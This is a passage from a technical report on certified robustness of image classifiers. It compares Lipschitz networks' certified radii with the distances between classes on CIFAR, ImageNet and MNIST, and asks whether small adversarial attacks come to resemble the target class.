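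Half the distance to the nearest image of another class is therefore about the largest radius a network can guarantee for both images at once. If certified radii were close to that limit, an attack would have to change an image by almost half the distance to another class. Much smaller radii would not rule out attacks that look like noise.

### The highest certified accuracy so far

The highest certified robust accuracy published for Lipschitz-constrained networks appears to be that of the LipNeXt networks of Hu and colleagues. The best of them overall reached these percentages, where an image counts as certified only if its label is also correct:

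| Test images | Correct | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | At 72/255 (0.28) | At 108/255 (0.42) | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, extra training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, extra training images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
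| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The extra images came from a diffusion model, which generates pictures in the style of the originals. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller pictures. For the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the network trained for the larger radius had an ordinary accuracy 16 percentage points lower than the other.

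Without extra images, an older design called AOL still does better at 108/255, where it certified 49.0% of the CIFAR-10 test set, though it labelled only 71.6% correctly. Hu and colleagues used a loss called EMMA instead of the hinge loss, so the table shows what Lipschitz constraints can currently guarantee rather than what the hinge loss contributes.

### What a radius looks like

Researchers write these radii as fractions of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a grey level. When the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 grey levels, or 1,296 values by one grey level each, since the square root of 1,296 is 36.

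A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 0.65 of a grey level. A change of length 108/255 alters each by about 2 grey levels, and a change of length 1 by 4.6.

The same radius allows a smaller average change per colour value in a larger picture. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size 1 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.66 of a grey level. An attacker could also reach that radius by changing 43% of the values by one grey level each. At a radius of 36/255, an even spread alters each value by 0.09 of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

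The certificates in the table therefore rule out only attacks whose changes hardly anyone would see. That is useful against the attacks that made adversarial examples famous, but a change slightly larger than the certified radius can be just as invisible, and the proof does not cover it.

### How far apart the classes are

The best-known measurements of the distance between classes are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). For every training image, they found the closest training image with a different label. They used L∞ distance, the largest difference in any single colour value. Two images that differ only by 0.3 in one value and 0.4 in another are 0.5 apart in L2 distance but 0.4 apart in L∞ distance.

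The closest pair was 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10 and 0.737 apart on MNIST. It was 0.180 apart on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, and 0.094 apart on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures, including identical ones labeled both "cat" and "dog".

These numbers are L∞ distances, so they can't be compared directly with the certified radii in the table, which are L2 distances. If two CIFAR images are 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, at least one value differs by that much and none differs by more. Their L2 distance could be anything from 0.212, if only one value differs, to 11.7, if all 3,072 values differ by 0.212.

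Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, also give the smallest L2 distances. They used samples from each data set, so the full sets may contain closer pairs.

| Data set | Smallest L2 distance between classes | Half of it | 36/255 as a share of half | 108/255 as a share of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 | 1.81 | 8% | 23% |
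| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.24 | 2.62 | 5% | 16% |

Even a radius of 108/255, at which most networks certify fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, is much smaller than the distance between classes. The gap is wider for a typical image, because 3.61 is the distance between the closest pair in the sample and most images lie farther from other classes.

For the full ImageNet, only a rough guess is possible. Enlarging a picture from 64 to 224 pixels per side multiplies L2 distances by about 3.5, so the Tiny-ImageNet figure would become about 18, and half of that is 9. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of the test images at a radius of 1, about a ninth of that half-distance.

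In MNIST, by contrast, the smallest distance between digits of different classes is 3.03, and half of that is 1.52. Brau and colleagues describe faulty MNIST certificates with a radius of 1.58. This is more than 1.52, so no valid method could certify both digits of the closest pair at that radius. For handwritten digits, the radii that researchers aim for are already close to the limit set by the data.

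Even a network with the largest possible certificates, equal to half the distance between classes, could have attacks that look like noise unless something else controlled their direction. On CIFAR-10, half the distance is 1.81, which averages 8.3 grey levels per value. A change of that size straight toward an image of the other class produces a blend of the two images, but spread over the picture at random, it looks like slight graininess.

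Yang and colleagues also measured these distances after giving the images random labels, and the results raise a doubt about what the distances mean. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and they conclude that different classes are much farther apart than images within a class. But the average distance from an image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour fell only from 0.479 to 0.476.

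When labels are assigned at random among ten classes, about nine in ten images have a different label from any given image, so the random-label average is nearly the same as the average distance to the nearest image of any class. On average, then, a CIFAR-10 photograph is less than 1% farther from the nearest image of another class than from the nearest image overall. On MNIST the difference is about 10% (0.990 against 0.902). The CIFAR-10 classes are well separated mostly because all the photographs are far from one another, not because each class forms its own cluster.

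The choice of distance may partly explain this. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) tests attacks in L∞ distance but measures the distance between classes in L2, on the grounds that L∞ distances between images are too similar to be informative. Across altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack tended to be higher when the classes were farther apart in L2, but the original MNIST was slightly more robust than a smoothed version whose classes were farther apart.

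### Small certificates and real attacks

Certificates can be loose, so a small certified radius doesn't prove that a small attack exists. On ImageNet, LipNeXt labels 41.0% of the test images correctly and certifies 22.4% at radius 1. The 18.6% that it labels correctly but doesn't certify may or may not have an attack within that radius, and Hu and colleagues report no attacks that would settle the question.

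Researchers attacking Lipschitz-constrained networks have found successful attacks far smaller than half the distance between classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chiron and colleagues, attacks of length at most 0.5 succeeded against the network with a Lipschitz constant of 4 on about 26% of the test images. That length is about a seventh of the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues measured between classes. Spread evenly over an image, a change of length 0.5 shifts each colour value by 2.3 grey levels.

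Even the network with a constant of 1 had such attacks on about 16% of the test images. This refutes the general idea that a Lipschitz constraint enforced during training makes every successful attack visibly large. It doesn't refute Serrurier and colleagues' claim about hinge-KR networks, because these networks were trained with cross-entropy and no KR term.

Many attacks of length 5 succeeded against the hinge-KR network in the eyeglasses experiment. We don't have a measured distance between faces with glasses and faces without, so we can't tell what fraction of that distance the attacks covered.

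Risse and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with a provable bound on its loss under attack, though not with a Lipschitz constraint. The network's error was 43% when the attack could change each colour value by up to one grey level, 57% at four levels and 73% at eight. Half of the smallest L∞ distance between classes on CIFAR-10 is 27 grey levels, so many of the successful attacks covered less than a third of that.

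Comparing networks at a single radius can be misleading, because the choice of radius can decide which one looks better. An adversarially trained network had fewer errors than this one at one grey level (38%) but more at eight (92%).

### Why an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues argue, with a short proof, that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, so the gap between radii and class distances need not mean that the task is impossible. They assume that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they label each image with the class that has the closest member.

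An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. For two classes, this is the half-difference of distances described earlier for the hinge loss.

Solely to show that neural networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some with the test images included in the training data, which they acknowledge is cheating. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 100%, and 99.99% under an attack that could change each colour value by 0.031. The accuracy under attack is not certified.

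The proof requires the distance from an image to a whole class, including every image that could belong to it. In practice only the training images are available, so the rule becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is hardly farther away than the nearest image overall, so this classifier can easily pick the wrong class for a new image.

The separation may also depend on how carefully people assembled the data. Yang and colleagues remark that some dogs look like cats, but that such pictures are mostly absent from standard data sets. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examines 13 non-image data sets and finds that only eight are fully separated. In the other five, some examples have nearly the same features but different labels, and separating the classes would require removing 3% to 32%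 of the examples.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used the distances between classes to calculate a limit on accuracy under attack. If an attacker can move images by up to β, they can move two images of opposite classes to the same point whenever the images are no more than 2β apart, and any classifier will then get at least one of them wrong. They took 2,000 images from each of two classes and computed how many such pairs they could form without using an image twice. If there were 200 pairs, for example, at least 200 of the 4,000 images would be misclassified under attack, so no classifier could be more than 95% accurate.

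They then trained ordinary networks on attacked images, but the networks' performance fell short of the limit. On CIFAR-10, with cats and horses as the two classes, training stopped converging once the attack budget β exceeded 1.5. At that budget, images from different classes conflict only if they are within 3.0 of each other, and the closest such pair in Risse and colleagues' sample is 3.61 apart. If the two samples are comparable, training failed while perfect accuracy under attack was still possible.

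### Why training does not find it

Researchers have attributed poor results to networks being too small or too constrained to fit the data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by training 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through the data, with a loss designed to produce a certified radius of 1. That radius is more than half of 1.81, which would be the limit for the closest pair. One of the networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy at that radius on the training images, but it did much worse on test images at every radius.

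The network therefore had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images but did not generalise. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in adversarially trained networks. Under attack, one of them classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. In another, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap from 43 to 26 percentage points, mostly because training accuracy fell. Accuracy under attack on test images rose by less than four points.

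Prach and Lampert's explanation is that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. In their extreme example, each input has 16 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the 65,536 combinations. A 17th coordinate is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other.

An ordinary classifier can achieve perfect accuracy using only the sign of the 17th coordinate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of 0.01. A robust classifier has to learn the rule for the other 16 coordinates, and because the rule is arbitrary, it must learn each combination separately. A training set of 1,000 examples covers at most 1.5% of the combinations, and the classifier's predictions on the rest are guesses, so its accuracy under attack, averaged over all possible rules, stays below 51%.

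In this example, inputs of different classes are at least 2 apart, because they must differ in one of the first 16 coordinates. Yang and colleagues' proof therefore applies, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Separation does not guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough to find that classifier.

Prach and Lampert also prove that if a robust classifier exists, the nearest-neighbour rule with L∞ distance always works given a large enough training set. For CIFAR-sized images whose classes are 0.2 apart, their formula requires 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. Real photographs have far more regularity than an arbitrary rule, so the true requirement must be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower.

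To test whether real images have anything like the faint 17th coordinate, the researchers split CIFAR-10 into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed the first 512 of the 3,072 directions, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy on test images. The last 1,024 directions hold just 0.02% of the variation, too little for robust classification even of the training images, yet an ordinary network classified 39% of the test images correctly using only these directions, compared with 10% for guessing.

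The strongest directions, by contrast, allow a robust fit but generalize poorly. The first 16 contain about 72% of the variation, and a 1-Lipschitz network using only these could robustly fit 97% of the training images. But even an ordinary network using them reached only about 43% accuracy on test images. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 directions and everything after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%. Much of what distinguishes a cat from a horse in these small photographs is apparently in patterns so faint that a small attack can overwrite them.

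Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points, while longer training alone had much less effect. At that rate, raising accuracy from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images instead of 50,000. It would probably take more, since the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. When they trained on the original CIFAR images, enlarging their network beyond a certain size raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. When they kept the network size fixed and added generated images to the training data, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose more at larger radii, by 6 points at 36/255, 9 points at 72/255 and nearly 12 points at 108/255.

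Capacity still matters when there is more data to fit. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. Prach and Lampert claim only that capacity is not the bottleneck with current amounts of training data, and they expect larger networks to help once there is much more.

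## When moving toward the other class does not look like it

If more data and larger networks solved the training problem, a classifier would have the largest certified radii its data allow, and its smallest attacks would move straight toward the other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier can already achieve both on its own training images, so we can use it to work out what such attacks would look like.

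### Double exposures

The classifier's score is the half-difference described earlier, which is 1-Lipschitz and has zero hinge loss on training images whose classes are at least 2m apart. With photographs of dogs as class +1 and photographs of cats as class −1, the score is ½ · (distance to the nearest training cat − distance to the nearest training dog). A training dog whose nearest training cat is 10 away scores 5. If no other training dog is closer to the midpoint between them, each unit of movement toward the cat, up to the midpoint, reduces the first distance by 1 and increases the second by 1, so the score falls by 1. The smallest attack therefore moves the image 5 units straight toward the cat photograph.

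The size claim and the direction claim hold about as well as they could. But the attack ends halfway between the two images, as with the superimposed 3 and 7, so a person would see a dog and a cat overlaid rather than a photograph of a cat. The appearance claim fails because a picture between two plausible pictures need not be plausible itself.

The attack is fainter still for new images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) studies classifiers that compare an image with a small set of learned typical examples, called prototypes, instead of with every training image. The boundary between two prototypes is flat. If a new dog image is 6 from the dog prototype and 8 from the cat prototype, and the prototypes are 7 apart, the distance to the boundary is (8² − 6²)/(2 · 7) = 2. The smallest attack adds 2/7 of the cat prototype to the image and subtracts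 2/7 of the dog prototype. Half the difference between the two distances, (8 − 6)/2, certifies a radius of only 1, half of what the exact formula guarantees.

Voráček and Hein used these classifiers to obtain better L2 robustness guarantees on MNIST than neural networks had achieved, but found that those based on pixel distance are not competitive on CIFAR-10.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites earlier work by Sascha Saralajew and colleagues, who found that attacks on prototype classifiers look like meaningful steps toward the target class. This gives some support to the claim that a successful attack must look like the other class. But this resemblance is easier to achieve with handwritten digits than with photographs, because digits are centred and similar in size, so blends of them make more sense.

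Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, put a prototype classifier on top of a network trained to keep its Lipschitz constant near 1. On MNIST, the classifier failed only when the digits were so heavily altered that a person might not recognise them, but the alterations made the digits unreadable rather than turning them into different digits. On CIFAR-10 and a small selection of ImageNet classes, changes that people would ignore still changed its prediction. They used a single-step attack, so a search for the smallest attack might have produced different images.

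Another possible reply is to let the classifier abstain unless the score is at least m away from zero. An attacker who wants a confident "cat" then has to push the score from 5 down to −m. With m = 3, the attack covers eight tenths of the way to the cat, and with m = 5 it reaches the cat. But the classifier gives no answer for images that score between −m and m. On CIFAR-10, where the nearest image of another class is hardly farther away than the nearest image overall, this classifier would abstain on most new photographs.

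### Changes that people see and the classifier ignores

A classifier can also give the same label after a picture's true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) set out to make such pictures from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm looked for the closest training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One version limited the number of changed pixels, and the other limited the L∞ distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

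| Limit on the change | Successful, by algorithm | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ distance 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The version that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of the digits, and its successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the pictures on a network whose developers had proved that it labels at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in L∞ distance. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the region in which it guaranteed that a 3 would keep the label "3" included pictures that people read as a 5.

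Networks without certificates had the same problem, and it was worse for the more robust ones. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network's labels never did.

Contrary to the premise, a picture within the certified radius can show something different from the original. The premise seemed to be supported by the fact that the closest MNIST digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in L∞ distance, but that figure only covers digits that somebody collected, centred and cleaned. People can also read digits that are not in MNIST, and some of these from other classes are much closer to the original.

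These pictures test the converse of the claim about successful attacks, because the picture changes class and the prediction stays the same. But they also provide a counterexample to the broad version of the claim. Suppose people read an altered picture as a 5 and the network labels it "3". Turning a genuine 5 that the network labels correctly into this picture changes the prediction from "5" to "3", although people see a 5 before and after. This may not be the smallest attack on that 5, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim about smallest attacks.

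A defender can reply that this wasn't a Lipschitz network trained with hinge loss, and that its certificate covered far larger changes than the certificates for such networks do. An L∞ distance of 0.4 on MNIST allows an L2 distance of up to 11.2, about seven times the 1.58 radius of the MNIST certificates discussed earlier. Turning 20 pixels from black to white changes the image by an L2 distance of 4.5, also well outside that radius.

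The same is true of photographs for now. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 norm 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of norm 22. The best certified radii on ImageNet are about 1.

The problem would appear if radii became as large as the distances between photographs seem to allow. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples. If the goldfinch were a training image and the nearest image of any other class were 100 away, a nearest-neighbour classifier could certify a radius of 50 around it. It would then be guaranteed to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Replacing a small object also takes a smaller change than replacing a large one, so the safe radius depends on the picture, and a single margin cannot suit the whole data set.

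In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train a network to handle both kinds of attack. An ordinary network labelled 80.0% of the handmade digits as people did, and adversarial training reduced this to 57.9%. Adding Tramèr and colleagues' generated digits to the training data made results worse at first, partly because the algorithm's labels were often wrong. With those labels, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

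Rauter and colleagues then asked ten people to relabel 500 of the generated digits and trained a network on both kinds of attack. This network got 71.0% of the handmade digits and 79.0% of the ordinary adversarial examples right. A network trained only on ordinary adversarial examples got 88.9% of them right. Training on both is a better compromise, but it provides no certificate.

### Distances closer to human judgment

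Double exposures and unnoticed pineapples both result from comparing pictures pixel by pixel, so a defender may want to measure distance differently. The best-known alternative is LPIPS, which compares a fixed neural network's internal activations on two pictures, using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. It matches human perception better than L2 distance.

Voráček and Hein proved that the half-difference certificate works for any symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. LPIPS does, so they could certify a prototype classifier in LPIPS distance. Khan and colleagues report that it reached 80.3% accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network had 71.6% accuracy, which fell to 9.8% under attack.

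The drawback is that the certificate no longer shows how many pixels an attacker has to change, or by how much. Khalid and Paaßen prove that if a change of length d in the picture moves the network's features by at most L·d, a certified radius of ε in feature space guarantees a radius of ε/L in pixels. Voráček and Hein used AlexNet for the features. If L were as large as the bound of nearly 800,000 that Szegedy and his co-authors calculated for that network, a feature-space radius of 1 would guarantee a pixel radius of only about a millionth.

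*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) derives a similar rule for nearest-neighbour classifiers with a learned distance. If the learned distance can change ten times as fast as L2 distance, the certified radius in pixels is a tenth of the half-difference.

Training the features to change slowly would reduce this loss. To do this, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if its features change too much. Their best MNIST classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack of L∞ size 0.2, while the accuracy of the unconstrained networks collapsed. But random samples can't cover every direction, so the result is not a certificate, as they acknowledge.

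A perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features may also share that network's vulnerability to adversarial changes. AlexNet misclassified images as "ostrich" after barely visible changes. If such changes also move its features a long way, an attack can be large in the LPIPS distance computed from those features and still be barely visible.

A distance that matched human judgment perfectly would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues define it as one under which every picture is closer to all pictures with the same true label than to any picture with a different label. They also prove that constructing it is as hard as solving the classification problem, because with such a distance and one example of each class, the nearest-neighbour rule would classify every picture correctly.

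### Shortcuts

Even with a good distance, the classes in a training set can differ in ways that have nothing to do with what defines them. For example, Tramèr and colleagues point out that in MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and that changes of 0.4 per pixel don't destroy this clue.

Their paper has a mathematical example of such a shortcut, which we can simplify to two features. The animal's shape s is 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and only the shape decides what the animal is. The background b is 1 in every training picture of a dog and −1 in every training picture of a cat. The score f = b is 1-Lipschitz and gives the two classes scores of 1 and −1, so with a margin of 1 its hinge loss is zero. The smallest attack on a dog has length 1 and changes only the background. This is a large change toward the cats, but the picture still shows a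 dog because the shape is the same.

The KR term is of limited help. The gap between the classes' average scores is 2 for f = b, and the largest possible gap is 2.24, for f = 0.447s + 0.894b. The smallest attack on this second score has length 1.12 and changes both features, but it changes the background twice as much as the shape. An attack that changes only the background needs a length of just 1.25. The KR term gives the most weight to whatever differs most between the classes in pixel terms, and a background often fills more of a photograph than the animal does.

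The cat and dog network of Serrurier and colleagues, which relies on eye colour and nose size, may be a real example. Neither feature makes an animal a cat, but the network could classify ordinary photographs very accurately without learning anything else about cats.

Serrurier and colleagues take their networks' agreement with human attention maps as a sign that the networks rely less on spurious correlations. This agreement is reasonable evidence against shortcuts in the background, but people also look at an animal's eyes and nose, so it can't rule out a shortcut there. They also cite a proof that optimal transport plans can coincide with causal counterfactuals, which show what would have been different if the cause had been different. Whether they do depends on the data. In the example above, the only available plan pairs dogs in front of one background with cats in front of the other.

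The most direct remedy is to break the correlation by training the network on images of dogs and cats in front of varied backgrounds, but this requires knowing in advance which features are irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The networks' labels matched people's more often on the altered digits, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

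An attack that changes only the eye colour can still be a good explanation because it shows the developer what the network is using, much as the loan applicant's pets reveal something about the bank's system. But it is then useful because the result does *not* look like the other class.

### Classes that shade into one another

Some classes have no gap between them. The face labels in the 2022 experiments include "mouth slightly open", "blurry" and "rosy cheeks", and each of these changes gradually into its opposite. Portraits with different labels can therefore be very close together, in which case their certified radii cannot be large. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same point in terms of the Lipschitz constant, which must be large near such a pair for any classifier with no training errors.

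More data can make this worse. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) considers classifiers that consult a fixed number of neighbours, in regions where the same input could belong to either class. As the training set grows, examples with both labels appear closer to any input there, so the distance an attacker has to move it shrinks to zero. Accuracy can remain high. For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the single-nearest-neighbour rule approaches 90.5% accuracy.

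In these regions the size claim fails, but the appearance claim can still be trivially true because the two classes look alike. For example, a tiny attack turns a barely open mouth into a barely closed one.

In the discussion below "Ironing Out the Squiggles", one commenter suspects that many categories people care about have no smooth boundary at all. The commenter's example is whether a business plan will be profitable, because a tiny change to the plan could lead to a slightly different decision and then to a completely different outcome. The commenter compares this to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. If the equation has several solutions, the one the method finds can depend on minute differences in the starting guess.

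Another participant replies that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to exist or to be learnable. This is true, as the 1-Lipschitz network that learned the snowflake curve shows. But no certificate can exceed the distance to the boundary, so certificates are tiny where the boundary is tangled, however well the network has learned it. A successful attack may also have nothing to resemble, since a profitable plan and its unprofitable neighbour can look practically the same. If the classifier is right about both, the change between them is a counterfactual in Freiesleben's sense, not an error.

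The discussion contains no evidence that ordinary visual classes are like this. A defender of the claim can reasonably limit it to classes that people tell apart by looking, such as faces with and without glasses, and let the classifier abstain on borderline cases.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The training loss depends only on the scores of the training examples. At any other point, the Lipschitz constraint limits how much the score can differ from theirs, and it allows a larger difference farther from those examples.

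Take the two training points from earlier, (3, 0) for class +1 and (−3, 0) for class −1, and compare the score f = a with the nearest-neighbour score. The two agree on both training points and separate them by the maximum of 6, so no hinge or hinge-KR loss can tell them apart. Their scores elsewhere are very different:

| Input | f = a | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1000, 0) | 1000 | 3 |
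| (3, 1000) | 3 | 0.009 |

The score f = a certifies a radius of 1,000 for an input that is nowhere near either class. At (3, 1000), the smallest attack on either classifier moves 3 units west and changes the label, but the result is still about 1,000 away from every example. Similarly, a network trained only on cats and dogs must label a photograph of a truck as one or the other, and an attack can change that label from "dog" to "cat" while the picture still shows a truck. Both examples violate the premise that the starting input belongs to one of the classes.

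The direction proof covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the data, so it does not apply to unrelated inputs such as trucks. But in high dimensions, even inputs from that distribution can be far from every training example. "Ironing Out the Squiggles" describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary cut through the spheres in places, so it did misclassify some points on them, and an attacker could search for those points.

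A Lipschitz constraint would not automatically prevent this. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the largest margin a 1-Lipschitz score can reach on all the points is 0.15. Even with that margin at every training point, the right label is guaranteed only within 0.15 of each one, and the regions around a million training points cover almost none of a sphere in 100 dimensions.

A classifier could instead learn to recognise inputs that belong to neither class. The one-class networks of Béthune and colleagues do something like this by training on artificial points around the data. This would deal with the truck, but it would also create a new boundary around each class. The shortest way out of the dog class may then lead to "neither", and the smallest successful attack would produce a spoiled picture of a dog rather than a picture of a cat.

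## Whether other robust classifiers show the same effect

A network can resist small attacks without a Lipschitz constraint or a hinge loss. If attacks on such networks also resemble the other class, the resemblance probably comes from robustness in general rather than from the hinge-KR loss. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and mainly concern two other defences.

Adversarial training, which served as a comparison in the eyeglasses experiment, repeatedly searches, usually with PGD, for the change within a fixed distance that most raises the loss on a training picture, then adjusts the network to give the altered picture its original label. This provides no certificate, since a better search might still find a change that works. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and averages the scores. A small change to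 the picture hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so the average cannot move far, and this limit gives a certificate. In practice the certificate holds only with high probability, because the average covers only a sample of the possible noise patterns.

### Readable gradients and large attacks

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people would consider relevant. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond rescaling and clipping the values for display.

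They then attacked both kinds of network with PGD. The attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals on the ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class on the robust ones. Tsipras and colleagues deliberately allowed changes much larger than those used in training, so that the effect would be visible. The L2 limit in training was 1.5 for MNIST, 0.314 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for Restricted ImageNet. Their results are compatible with the eyeglasses experiment, where attacks on the adversarially trained network were barely visible, because those attacks stopped just past the decision boundary.

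They also blended each original with its attacked version in varying proportions and found the intermediate images plausible. These images are more plausible than the nearest-neighbour classifier's double exposures, perhaps because the attacks reshape what is already in the picture instead of laying a second photograph over it. They don't report at which blend the label changed, so we can't tell whether it changed before or after a person would have noticed a difference.

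*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar result for handwritten digits, using an MNIST network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained adversarially. The network's accuracy held up until the L2 size of the attacks reached about 4. At that size, PGD deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. However, the closest digits of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample are only 3.03 apart. An attack of size 4 can therefore sometimes replace a digit with a real one from another class, so some resemblance is expected. The essay also notes that some of the pictures still contained meaningless specks, and that other kinds of attack could still defeat the network.

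Kaur, Cohen and Lipton repeated the experiment with randomized smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, then used 300 steps of PGD to raise the score of a chosen target class, changing each picture by at most 40 in L2 distance. The attacked pictures took on coherent features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one.

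With noise of standard deviation 1, the attack tended to produce a single instance of the target class, but with 0.25 it scattered features across the picture. When the attack started from a blurry random image instead of a photograph, the result resembled the target class but was often incoherent. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

An attack of size 40 is again much larger than the smallest one. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by 26 grey levels on average, and its size is almost a third of the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures. With this amount of noise, even a smoothed score of 0.999 for the predicted class certifies a radius of only about 1.5.

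### Smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint

Kaur and colleagues present smoothing as an alternative to adversarial training, but their appendix shows that it is closely related to the networks in this report. Suppose there are two classes, and p is the smoothed score of class +1, between 0 and 1. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then

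σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

is a 1-Lipschitz score, whatever the original network was. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it certifies a radius of 0.64.

The smoothing experiment therefore can't separate the effect of robustness from that of a Lipschitz constraint. It does show that large attacks can look meaningful without a hinge loss or a KR term, since the network was trained on noisy pictures with neither. Adversarial training shows that an explicit Lipschitz constraint isn't necessary either.

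Kaur and colleagues mostly attacked averages of the network's raw outputs, taken before the step that converts them into scores between 0 and 1, rather than the smoothed scores themselves. The Lipschitz result doesn't cover those averages. They chose this method because the pictures looked more like the target class than when they attacked the smoothed scores directly. The resemblance therefore depends partly on how the attacker searches, as in the early experiment of Biggio and colleagues.

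### Penalising the gradient

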